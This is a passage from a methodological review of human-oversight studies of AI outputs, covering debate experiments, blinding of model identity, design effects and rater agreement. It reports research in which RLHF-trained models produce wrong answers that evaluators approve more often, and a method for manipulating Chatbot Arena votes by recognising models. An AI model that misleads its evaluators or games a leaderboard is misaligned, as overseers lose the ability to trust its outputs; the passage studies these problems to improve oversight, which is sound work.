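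With only four stories, Liu and colleagues had good reason to show each participant only one dialogue. All dialogues about a story began with the same two speeches, so anyone who judged a second one would already have known the case. Participants could have judged a dialogue about a different story, but they had by then answered questions about whether either side seemed biased. The researchers asked these questions after the verdict so that judges would not look for bias while reading, and participants who had answered them would have known to look for it in a second dialogue.

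The single-dialogue design does not remove every source of bias. The researchers kept a manipulated dialogue only if it had moved at least one of six language models towards the side with the trick and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore come from arguments chosen for their influence, not from typical debates. The researchers also excluded 31 of 400 participants for reading too fast or failing a question about the story. They asked that question after the verdict, so a long or confusing argument could have caused some of the failures.

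Order can also matter within a single debate. Liu and colleagues' judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. That side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap could mean either that speaking first is an advantage or that the first two stories were easier. The researchers would have had to run each story in both orders to separate these explanations.

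Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, limited each participant to one debate so that nothing would carry over from an earlier one. They recruited 507 people on Prolific for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half held a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers prepared every debate in both orders.

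Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy experiment, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Each experiment had its own participants, so each result comes from far fewer than 507 people. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 giving 38 right answers before the debate and 53 after it.

The debate group's low starting point also makes its improvement harder to interpret. The other four groups started between 50% and 52%, so this one may have been unlucky with its first answers. If its members had guessed both times, regression to the mean alone would be expected to raise their score from 41% to 50%. That could not explain the whole gain. Another group, which read debates before discussing them, also improved by 11 points, from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The true benefit is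 probably nearer to 11 points than to 16.

Nobody took part in both formats, so any direct comparison of debate with consultancy is between different people. The final accuracies differ by about 9 points, but the margin of error is about 15 points either way if the consultancy group had 80 members, as its percentages suggest. The study's evidence that debate beats consultancy therefore depends heavily on the verdicts people gave before the debate or consultancy.

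In another experiment by Carro and colleagues, participants read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people questioned about the claim they had read about. If this effect is real, reading one debate prepares people for related questions, so researchers would need to avoid repeating topics as well as questions. However, the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, so chance could explain the result. The researchers had also told the debaters to stay consistent with a general position on the topic, which made it easier to apply their arguments to other claims.

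### What a single verdict cannot show

In studies with one verdict per person, every evaluator is a beginner, so some mistakes may come from unfamiliarity with the screen or the format. Liu and colleagues' practice round partly addresses this problem, but it cannot make judges as experienced as those of Khan and colleagues. Researchers also cannot tell from a single verdict whether evaluators grow tired, or start to trust a model after several good answers. This is a serious limitation when studying raters who judge hundreds of outputs, but a minor one when studying someone's first encounter with a chatbot.

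These studies also cannot show whether all evaluators share a weakness or only some have it. Suppose that evaluators approve 40% of wrong outputs. Every evaluator could have a 40% chance of being misled by each output, or 40% of evaluators could approve everything while the rest are never misled. With one wrong output per person, both possibilities give the same data. With two wrong outputs per person, 16% of people would approve both in the first case and 40% would in the second. The difference matters to a company because better screening would solve the second problem but not the first. Wen and colleagues could check whether a few gullible evaluators explained their result only because each person had judged many outputs from both models.

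Researchers cannot tell how consistent an evaluator is by asking only different questions, however many they ask, because a different verdict may reflect the different question. To measure consistency, they have to repeat a few questions. They can do this near the end of a study, or preferably some weeks later, and leave the second verdicts out of the main results. Some of the agreement between the two verdicts may come from memory, so the rate of agreement is best read as an upper limit on the evaluator's consistency.

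## Hiding which model produced the answer

Evaluators who have never seen a question before may still judge the answer by who wrote it. A programmer might run two tests on a program they know came from a company's newest model, but five on one from a model they have never heard of. Researchers often use blinding to keep such facts from evaluators. Wen and colleagues, for example, hid whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

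### What researchers can hide

| Hidden fact | Bias it guards against | How it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name | Trusting a famous model, or checking an unknown one harder | The model names itself or has a recognisable style |
| Whether a person or a machine wrote the text | General attitudes to AI | Style, or the wording of the recruitment notice |
| Which version is the trained one | Expecting training to have improved the model | The trained version's answers are longer, or always come second |
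| The study's hypothesis | Giving researchers the result they seem to want | Consent forms, and questions asked along the way |
| The model's accuracy | Approving by the odds instead of by checking | Feedback on earlier items |

Researchers can hide some of these facts and reveal others. Recchia and colleagues, for instance, told evaluators that the model was usually right. Hiding the hypothesis can help even when participants discover the other hidden facts. *Recommendations for Designing, Conducting, and Reporting Feeding Trials in Nutrition Research* suggests that people who correctly guess which diet they are on may report less biased results if they don't know what the trial is for. Similarly, an evaluator who recognises the newer model has less reason to favour it if the study seems to be about the interface. Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict for a related reason.

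A fair comparison needs both blinding, which hides the model that produced each output, and random assignment, which decides by chance who judges it. If researchers assign outputs at random but print the model's name above each one, both models get equally good evaluators, but those evaluators may expect more of one model. If researchers hide the names but send all the new model's outputs to the evaluators who signed up last, the evaluators have no reason to favour either model, but one model may get more careless evaluators.

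### The same text under different labels

Researchers can easily test how much a label matters by showing people identical text and changing only the stated source. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) did this in *Label Over Logic?* with 505 people on Prolific. Each participant rated the logic of 32 news story comments, half of which contained a fallacy, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five stated sources for the comments: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, an AI with human assistance, or none.

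Sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label. Fallacious ones averaged 2.40 with no label and 2.53 with the AI label, but 3.35 with the human label and 3.37 with the label "human with AI assistance". The human label therefore shrank the gap between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to 0.5. If these ratings were verdicts, it would have raised the false positive rate without raising approval of right answers, which is a loss of sensitivity and not just a shift in criterion. People who saw the "human" or "human with AI assistance" label also finished in roughly 25 minutes instead of 28, so they may have checked less, but they were no less confident.

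The result held when Nahar and colleagues looked only at the 415 people who could correctly name their label afterwards. The comments were short, and fallacies were far more common among them than in what most people read. The AI label had almost the same effect as no label, which may be the most useful detail for oversight studies. Reminding evaluators that they are checking a machine might do little harm, but a study that mixes human and AI advisers could distort its comparison by labelling them.

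In another experiment, reported by The Debrief, 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts on topics such as food safety and heart health, some with a notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". With the notice, people rated true posts as less credible and often rated false ones as more credible. This conflicts with Nahar and colleagues' results for the AI label, perhaps because judging facts differs from judging arguments. But in both experiments the label affected how well people separated good content from bad, so an average approval rate would have missed much of the harm.

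Most other label experiments use material with no right answer, so they can only show whether a label changes approval. Their results vary a lot:

- In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose between stories by an AI and by a human. They picked the AI's text 47.8% of the time when the labels were true and 61.5% when the researchers had swapped them. The effect was similar with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the label described an "award-winning AI".
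- In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice. Text by a language model scored higher for quality than text by people (4.05 against 3.46), whatever the label. The AI label did lower ratings of emotional empathy, from 3.41 to 3.08.
- *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect on ratings of short fiction. Stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with none. The reported statistics imply about 250 readers, too few to rule out a gap of nearly half a standard deviation between the human and AI labels.
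- PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a policy message attributed to a human expert, to an expert AI or to nobody. The AI label did not stop the message from persuading people.

Source labels may influence experts too. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* quotes researchers who found that experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they did not know the source.

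These labels all concern whether a person or an AI produced the text, but an oversight study usually compares two models. There is much less evidence on whether a famous model's name affects verdicts. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) compares this to a placebo effect, and predicts that people who choose a model described as lower-performing will be less satisfied with it even if the underlying technology is the same. Neither satisfaction nor a general rating measures whether someone catches a mistake, so the size of the bias in an oversight study is mostly a guess. Hiding the name takes so little effort that it is justified even if the size of the bias is unknown.

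### How evaluators can recognise a hidden model

Removing the name from an answer leaves many other clues to its source. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots wrote a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3%. Limiting their answers to one paragraph of at most 100 words reduced this to 93.0%, and banning lists, bold type and other formatting reduced it to 91.4%. Accuracy stayed above 90% even after another model rephrased or translated the texts.

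Two versions of one model can also be easy to tell apart. In 96.8% of cases, Sun and colleagues could tell a model's raw version, trained only to continue text, from the version trained to follow instructions. They found it harder to tell four sizes of one model apart, and were right 59.8% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Wen and colleagues' two models probably differed less than the raw and instruction-trained versions did, because both models had already learned to answer in the required form.

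Models have remained identifiable since these 2025 results. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six newer models, including GPT-5.2, still formed separate clusters by style, although the models were meant to imitate particular people. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the strongest models can now identify a human or AI author from a single text.

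Public voting leaderboards give people a reason to exploit such clues. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until a user has voted, so that a company's reputation doesn't influence the vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested how well someone could identify the models anyway, using 22 models from the site. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each prompt and trained a simple classifier to distinguish one target model's answers from the rest, a task where guessing would be right half the time. With well-chosen prompts, a classifier that used only word counts was over 95% accurate for most models. One that used only the length of the answer was between 63% and 78% accurate.

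In simulations, an attacker who could recognise models this well needed 557 votes to push the leading model down to second place, and 3,127 to lift the fifth-placed model to first. Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attack of this kind and worked with the researchers on defences.

An easier way to identify a model is to ask it. "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time for every model tested, though usually not the exact version. Chatbot Arena discards votes where a model's reply reveals its identity, but this doesn't stop people from using the question to identify models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used it to trace 64 unreleased models on the site to ten companies and could not identify another 14. Oversight studies that show fixed answers can search them for model names beforehand. Studies in which evaluators talk to the model, such as consultancies,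 have to filter its replies as they arrive.

Evaluators may not recognise models as well as a classifier does, because the classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples, while an evaluator may see 30 answers and never learn who wrote any of them. People get better with expertise. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), expert annotators distinguished human from machine text 87.6% of the time across about 9,000 examples, whereas Clark and colleagues' untrained workers did no better than chance. But distinguishing human from machine text is easier than telling two models apart.

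However, a model's style can bias evaluators even if they can't identify the model. Suppose half the answers come from a model that writes in bullet points and is wrong 60% of the time, and half from one that writes in paragraphs and is wrong 30% of the time. If evaluators see the right answer after each verdict, they may notice the pattern. Someone who then rejects every list and approves every paragraph will be right on 60% of the first model's answers and 70% of the second's, or 65% overall, without reading any of them. Withholding feedback makes this pattern harder to learn. So does choosing questions that both models get right equally often, as Wen and colleagues largely did.

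The judges in Michael and colleagues' study learned clues of this kind. One tip from their feedback sessions was that an AI adviser giving few quotations, or ones unrelated to its argument, was probably defending the wrong answer.

### Asking evaluators to guess

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking evaluators which model they think wrote each output. Medical researchers have done this for decades, and often score the guesses with an index that Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004. As Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, explain, it has a separate value for each treatment, or in an oversight study for each model:

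Bang's index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses, including "don't know".

A value of 1 means that everyone guessed right, −1 that everyone guessed wrong, and 0 that right and wrong guesses were equally common. Researchers commonly treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding, but the cut-off is only a convention.

Suppose that evaluators in two studies each guess the source of 100 outputs from a new model and 100 from an old one.

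| | Guess "new" | Guess "old" | Don't know | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A, new model | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Study A, old model | 50 | 20 | 30 | −0.30 |
| Study B, new model | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Study B, old model | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0.30 |

Blinding worked in study A but failed in study B, although the index for the new model alone suggests that it failed in both. Evaluators in study A say "new" just as often when the output is old as when it is new, so they cannot tell the models apart, and the two indices add up to zero. In study B the indices add up to 0.60 because evaluators do recognise the models. The sum works like sensitivity, while the index for one model alone also reflects a general preference for one guess.

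The guesses also allow a rough estimate of how much damage recognition could do. In study B, evaluators believe that an output is new 30 percentage points more often when it really is. If believing this, instead of believing that the output is old, raises approval by 10 points, recognition adds

0.30 × 10 = 3 points

to the measured difference between the models. In general, when "don't know" is equally common for both models, the bias is half the sum of the two indices multiplied by the effect of the belief. Either factor can make it small. This is why, as Muñoz Laguna and colleagues note, beliefs that are unrelated to the actual treatment often cause very little bias. By the same reasoning, recognition is unlikely to explain the rise of 18 to 24 points in Wen and colleagues' false positive rates. Even if every evaluator had recognised every output, believing that an output came from the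 trained model would have had to raise approval of wrong answers by that much.

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* tested blinding in a setting close to AI oversight. Cardiologists reviewed 3,495 first readings of heart scans, each made by either an AI or a sonographer, and then guessed which had made it. They were right on 32.3%, wrong on 24.2% and unsure about the rest. Bang's index was 0.075 for one group and 0.088 for the other, well within the usual limits. Still, 57% of the definite guesses were right, more than chance would explain in a sample this large.

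The cardiologists made substantial changes to 16.8% of the AI's readings and 27.2% of the sonographers', a difference of 10.4 points. Half the sum of the blinding indices is about 0.08, so recognition would account for only about 8 of those points even in the implausible case where cardiologists changed every reading they believed was a sonographer's and none they believed was the AI's. The blinding was imperfect but good enough to support the trial's conclusion.

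In a similar trial, *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists guessed whether a diagnosis came from an AI or a junior colleague. They were right 26.8% of the time and wrong 24.9%, which gave blinding indices very close to zero.

### What a guess can and cannot reveal

People may answer "don't know" out of ignorance or caution. If 15 of 100 people guess, all correctly, and the other 85 say "don't know", Bang's index is only 0.15. Researchers can ask the unsure people to guess anyway. In a surgical trial described in *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, this changed the index from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. Each group had only 13 people, so a few answers caused these changes, but oversight studies with a dozen evaluators would have the same problem.

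A correct guess may also result from the verdict instead of influencing it. Patients who recover tend to conclude that they got the real drug, and an evaluator who finds an answer convincing may conclude that it came from the better model. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) argues that people attribute AI-generated art to a human when they love it. Part of its evidence comes from 230 people who rated ten poems and guessed the author of each only after rating it, so the guess could not have influenced the rating. If a newly trained model is more persuasive, evaluators could therefore guess its outputs correctly even if their verdicts were unbiased.

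This ambiguity has made medical researchers doubt the value of testing whether blinding worked. A review cited in *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* found that only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials reported such a test. CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting trials, no longer calls for one. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects* attributes this partly to the difficulty of telling whether people guess their treatment because it works, or whether it seems to work because they guessed it. The article calls the decision regrettable because it makes the effects of expectations harder to study.

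The timing of the question matters too. An early guess is less affected by results, but asking early alerts people that there is something to guess. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* compared the two timings by randomly assigning women in two fertility trials to guess their treatment early or late. Oversight studies can avoid alerting the main evaluators, because outputs, unlike treatments, can go to more than one person. Researchers can show the same outputs to separate people who only guess the source and never judge whether the answer is right. How often these people guess correctly measures how recognisable the models are, but not what the main evaluators believed. It is therefore still worth asking the main evaluators once, at the end, which model they think produced the outputs and why.

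In the study by Michael and colleagues, participants could not see who held the other roles in a debate. The judge saw each round's speeches only after both debaters had submitted them, because liars often took longer to write. On a form at the end, the researchers asked participants, "Do you know or can you guess who else was in this debate?" They published the question but no tally of the answers. The guesses would have been hard to interpret, because participants had already learned the correct answer by then and so knew who had been lying.

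Many guesses may well have been right, because the participants were a small group who discussed their debates together for months. Human and AI advisers were probably even easier to tell apart, since human consultants quoted an average of 402 characters of the story per round and GPT-4 only 169. The tips for judges also included prompting AI advisers as one would prompt ChatGPT, which is useful only to judges who know that the adviser is an AI. Comparisons between human and AI advisers in that study may therefore partly reflect what judges expected of each.

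### Blinding leaves the style in place

Hiding a model's name does not hide its writing style, which may influence evaluators more than the name does. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this by having eight language models judge medical answers, including their own. The models favoured their own answers when the names were hidden, and this bias fell by only about 8% when the researchers revealed the names on the same 200 questions. Almost all of the bias must therefore have come from the answers themselves, for instance from their format or manner of reasoning. People may react differently to names, but the design would work equally well with human evaluators.

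Whether researchers should also try to remove differences in style depends on their question. Someone who wants to know which of two models finds more correct answers could have a third model rewrite all the answers in the same plain format. Wen and colleagues needed to hide the label but keep the style, because the trained model's persuasive style was part of the treatment. Rewriting the answers would have removed part of what they were measuring.

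Rewriting is useful as an extra condition. Suppose evaluators approve 40% of the old model's wrong answers and 60% of the new model's, but after rewriting they approve 42% and 50%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, so roughly 12 points came from wording and the rest from something the rewriting didn't change, such as the choice of evidence. The estimate depends on the rewriting model, which may correct a mistake or make a clumsy argument more persuasive. Researchers would need to check that wrong answers were still wrong in the same way.

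### Real overseers know what they are checking

The most practical objection to blinding is that most people who rely on AI know which system they are using. Programmers know which coding assistant their company pays for, and doctors know the name of their software. Recchia and colleagues designed their experiments around this point. Hiding the source removes people's beliefs about the system's competence, along with any excessive trust that goes with them.

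*Blinding in Clinical Trials* describes the same tension in medicine. Explanatory trials test whether a treatment works under ideal conditions, and blinding suits them. Pragmatic trials are meant to predict what will happen in routine care, where patients know what they are taking. An oversight study can have either aim. Researchers have to hide the source if they want to find out whether RLHF makes a model's answers more misleading, because otherwise the trained model's reputation could produce the difference. If they want to predict how many mistakes a hospital's staff will miss, they should tell evaluators what the staff will know about the source.

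With enough evaluators, one study can do both, by randomly assigning half of them to see the models' true names. Suppose these are the resulting false positive rates:

| | Name hidden | True name shown |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 35% |
| New model | 50% | 60% |
| Difference | 10 points | 25 points |

The new model's answers alone are 10 points more misleading. In use, the difference would be 25 points, because people relax when they see the new model's name and become more careful when they see the old one's. A company choosing between better training and a warning on the screen would want to know both numbers. Showing the true names also deceives no one. Swapping the names would involve deception, but it would show whether a name has the same effect on both models' answers.

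The figures in the right-hand column would go out of date sooner, because a model that seems impressive at its launch may seem old-fashioned a year later, and its name will then affect verdicts differently even though the answers are the same. Seeing a model's name is also a weak substitute for months of using it. Someone whose assistant has been right a hundred times in a row may trust it far more than an evaluator who has only read its name, so even an unblinded study can underestimate how much real overseers miss.

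Hiding model names is realistic for some kinds of oversight. Chatbot Arena's users vote before they learn which models they compared, and Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on those votes. In a study of what these voters reward, a blinded evaluator is in much the same position as the people whose judgements trained the model.

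## How many evaluators and questions a result rests on

Like the other precautions described so far, hiding the source keeps a comparison from favouring one model, but chance can still shift the result either way. The size of that shift depends on how many evaluators and questions a study used, and the total number of verdicts is a poor guide to either number.

### Why 500 judgements are not 500 independent facts

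Each comparison by Wen and colleagues needed about 500 verdicts, because two models each answered 250 questions. Thirty-five people judged the answers to the reading questions, but only ten judged the programs. If one of those ten never tests programs on large numbers, all fifty or so of that person's verdicts share the same weakness. Another verdict from that person therefore adds less information than one from a new evaluator.

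Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of verdicts per evaluator, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from consistent differences between evaluators. The effective number of verdicts is the total number divided by the design effect. It is how many independent verdicts would give as much information as the ones collected.

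If ρ is 0.05 and the average error rate is 45%, individual evaluators' error rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which is a modest spread.

| 500 verdicts from | Verdicts each | Design effect | Effective number | Margin of error on a 45% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people | 1 | 1 | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 35 people | 14.3 | 1.66 | about 300 | ±5.6 points |
| 10 people | 50 | 3.45 | about 145 | ±8.1 points |

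Asking the same ten people for more verdicts soon adds little. If they gave 1,000 instead of 500, the effective number of verdicts would rise only from 145 to 168, and it could never exceed 10 / 0.05 = 200.

### Which differences cancel

The table applies to a single error rate. A comparison between two models can be more precise if every evaluator judges both, because consistent differences between evaluators then largely cancel, as in the counterbalanced assignment example.

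Differences in how much the model affects each person do not cancel, and they make the comparison between models uncertain. Suppose a careful evaluator's error rate rises from 30% on the old model's outputs to 35% on the new one's, while a hasty evaluator's rises from 50% to 75%. These rises of 5 and 25 points average 15, but two other people could easily have produced a different average.

The same is true of questions. If both models answer every question, a hard question raises both error rates and has little effect on the comparison. But the new model may be much more misleading than the old one on some questions and no more misleading on others, so the result depends on which questions the study uses.

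Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe statistical models that keep these sources of variation apart. For an oversight study, let y be 1 if evaluator i gives a wrong verdict on question j, and 0 if the verdict is right. Let c be ½ for the new model and −½ for the old one. Then

y = β + D·c + (aᵢ + bᵢ·c) + (qⱼ + sⱼ·c) + gᵢⱼ + e

- β is the average error rate over both models, and D is the difference between them, which the study wants to estimate.
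- aᵢ is how much more error-prone this evaluator is than average, and bᵢ is how far the evaluator's own difference between the models departs from D.
- qⱼ and sⱼ are the same two quantities for the question.
- gᵢⱼ is how hard this evaluator finds this particular question, for example because the evaluator happens to know the subject.
- e is everything else, including luck.

The terms with subscripts are called random effects. Researchers use them to treat the evaluators and questions as samples from larger groups, and they estimate how much each term varies. For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers usually fit a version that uses log-odds instead of percentages, but the simple version is enough to compare designs.

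### What each way of assigning questions costs

The variance of the estimated difference follows from the model. Vₐ is the variance of the aᵢ, and the other V terms are defined in the same way. The table compares four ways to collect 500 verdicts on two models' answers to 250 questions. Its last column gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true difference. The standard errors assume Vₐ = 0.0125, V_b = 0.01, V_s = 0.04, V_g = 0.03 and Vₑ = 0.15, which correspond to standard deviations of 11, 10, 20, 17 and 39 points.

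| Design | Evaluators | Variance of the estimated difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated: one evaluator judges both answers to a question | 25 | V_b/25 + V_s/250 + 4Vₑ/500 | 4.2 points |
| Counterbalanced: everyone judges both models, but never the same question twice | 25 | V_b/25 + V_s/250 + 4(V_g + Vₑ)/500 | 4.5 points |
| Each evaluator judges only one model | 25 | (V_b + 4Vₐ)/25 + V_s/250 + 4(V_g + Vₑ)/500 | 6.3 points |
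| One question per person | 500 | (V_b + 4Vₐ)/500 + V_s/250 + 4(V_g + Vₑ)/500 | 4.1 points |

Repeating questions removes only V_g, the variation in how well particular evaluators suit particular questions. Under these assumptions, that reduces the standard error by just 0.3 points. If V_g were as large as Vₑ, at 0.09 each, repetition would reduce the standard error from 4.5 to 3.6 points. Even then, the precision lost by forbidding repeats would be small compared with the bias that a remembered verdict can cause, which was 7.5 points in the earlier example.

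Showing each evaluator only one model is much more expensive, because the differences between evaluators (Vₐ) no longer cancel. Asking each person only one question avoids this problem, since the differences average out very well across 500 people, but researchers must then recruit and instruct 500 people instead of 25.

### Why more people cannot make up for too few questions

V_s/250 is tiny in all four designs, but with four questions it becomes V_s/4, and hiring more evaluators does not reduce it. With the same assumed variances and one verdict per person, the standard errors are:

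| People | 4 questions | 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.3 points | 9.4 points |
| 400 | 10.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 10,000 | 10.0 points | 3.3 points |

A study with 100 people and 40 questions is more precise than one with 10,000 people and four questions. With four questions, the standard error cannot fall below 20/√4 = 10 points however many people take part, because the new model's answers to those four may be unusually good or bad.

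Many analyses average each person's verdicts over the questions and then test whether the result would hold for other people, but not whether it would hold for other questions. Judd and colleagues, citing a 1973 paper by the psychologist Herbert Clark, say this leads researchers to report far too many effects that new questions may not reproduce. Repeating the study on new people with the same questions would not reveal the mistake, since any quirk of the questions would reappear. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends that replications use new but comparable material, and often more of it.

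The same limit applies to studies of misuse. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want AI safety research to measure how much more harm people could do with a frontier model than with conventional tools. If such a study gave three tasks to 1,000 people, researchers would learn a lot about those three tasks but little about others.

### Published results, counted this way

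Liu and colleagues had 369 judges but only four detective stories. Their main analysis predicts a judge's verdict from which side used a rhetorical trick and has no term for the story. Each story had tricks on both sides equally often, so differences in the stories' overall difficulty cancel out. But the effect of the tricks may still have varied between stories, and the published interval, 2.9 to 14.2 points around an estimate of 8.6, mostly leaves this variation out because it comes from resampling the judges' verdicts.

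How much variation would it take to change the conclusion? The interval implies a standard error of about 2.9 points. If the effect had a standard deviation of 7 points between stories, four stories would add 7/√4 = 3.5 points of their own, and together

√(2.9² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.5 points.

The interval would then run from about −0.3 to 17.5, which just includes zero. A spread of 7 points is not implausible, so the study shows that the tricks worked on these four stories and gives weaker evidence that they would work on others.

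Their finding that judges did better when the side accusing the culprit spoke first is less well supported. The p-value was below 0.001, but that calculation treats all 369 judges as independent, when the comparison is between two stories and two others. Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. There are six ways to choose two stories out of four, so even if the order made no difference, the two easiest stories would both have landed in the first group one time in six.

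Differences between stories also make it hard to tell whether judges should be advised to look for physical evidence. The 56 judges who based their verdict on such evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else, but 53 of the 56 had one of the two easiest stories. In one of these stories, judges who cited physical evidence did much better than the rest (85% against 25%), but in the other they did worse (63% against 76%). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of the stories limits what this result can show.

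Recchia and colleagues planned to analyse their Prolific experiment using models with random effects for both people and questions. Some of these models failed to converge, meaning the software did not reach a best estimate. Others gave a "singular fit", which often means that the software estimated one of the variances as zero. They therefore also reported simpler models without random effects. Where both versions worked, their results agreed closely. For instance, people moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong, with p = 0.02 in the simple model and 0.03 in the full one.

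The failures are unsurprising, because each person answered only four questions and about four people saw each question, which is very little data for estimating how much people or questions vary. With so few answers per person and per question, ignoring the clustering also does little harm. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is only 1.15. A study with fifty verdicts per person could not drop its random effects so safely. If its full model failed, it should remove only the terms that the data cannot support, and keep at least the terms for steady differences between evaluators and between questions.

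One experiment by Carro and colleagues had a different kind of cluster, an online room where two to four people discussed a debate. People who have just talked to each other no longer give independent verdicts, so the researchers used tests that treat each room as a unit. If ρ were 0.5 after a discussion among three people, the design effect would be 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, and 120 people would count as 60.

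In the experiment that asked about a related claim after the debate, the analysis clustered by topic, of which there were ten. The main result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from an ordinary paired test without clustering (p = 0.028), although about nine people read debates on each topic. If the correlation ρ between how people on the same topic changed their minds were 0.05, the design effect would be 1.4, which could be enough to push the p-value above 0.05.

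Wen and colleagues have the opposite problem, with many questions but few programmers. Their per-evaluator tests allow for differences between people. But their false positive rates rest on fewer than the full 500 verdicts, because they count only questions that both models got wrong, roughly 100 of the 250. With the variances assumed above, the standard error of the rise in the false positive rate would be about 7 points for both tasks. The rises of about 24 points in reading are well above what chance would explain. The 18-point rise in programming is less certain, and having only ten programmers would matter much more if the effect of the model varied more between people than assumed here.

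### Measuring agreement

A study that collects two or more verdicts on the same output can also measure how far its evaluators agree. The plain percentage is misleading, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree nearly always, even if neither reads the outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of outputs on which two evaluators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each approves. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

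Suppose two evaluators judge 100 outputs. Both approve 60, both reject 10, and they disagree on 30. Each approves 75 in total. They agree 70% of the time, but chance alone would give

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%,

so κ = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed share of disagreements, 0.30 in the example. Dₑ is the share that would result from shuffling all the verdicts at random among the outputs. There are 200 verdicts, of which 150 are approvals, so

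Dₑ = 2 × 150 × 50 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.377,

and α = 1 − 0.30 / 0.377 ≈ 0.20, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible, because it can handle any number of evaluators, missing verdicts and graded answers such as confidence ratings. This makes it better suited to a study where different people judge different outputs.

Correcting for chance agreement can greatly change how reliable a set of ratings appears. In Liu and colleagues' study, two researchers independently sorted the judges' written explanations. They agreed 80% of the time on the main reason for the verdict, and equally often on whether the judge had hinted at a bias. A rough estimate of chance agreement, based on the final counts, gives a kappa of about 0.74 for reasons but only 0.21 for hints of bias. The second figure is low because most explanations contained no such hint, so the researchers would often have agreed on "none"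 by chance.

Agreement can be very high when the instructions specify exactly what to look for. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how AI systems that control robots respond to risks. Two experts checked whether each response named the source of the risk and a suitable next action, and included any clarifying question or safety constraint that the situation required. Their kappa was at least 0.97 on every item.

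### When high agreement means shared mistakes

How much agreement comes from evaluators seeing the truth, and how much from making the same mistakes? The verdicts of Wen and colleagues' programmers allow a rough answer. They correlated with the gold labels at 0.49. If the correctness of the programs were the only thing that two programmers' verdicts had in common, the verdicts would correlate with each other at

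0.49 × 0.49 ≈ 0.24.

The actual figure was 0.63, so most of the agreement must have come from something else the programmers shared. Their habit of trying only a few simple tests is an obvious candidate. A majority vote among programmers with this habit would remove the mistakes they make separately, such as misreading a line, but keep those that most of them share.

### When low agreement means a hard question

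Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble in labelled data: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the labellers' identity. Each needs a different remedy. More time may help evaluators who make careless errors, and clearer instructions may help if the task is ambiguous. Neither will help if evaluators lack the information to answer or if the question has no single right answer.

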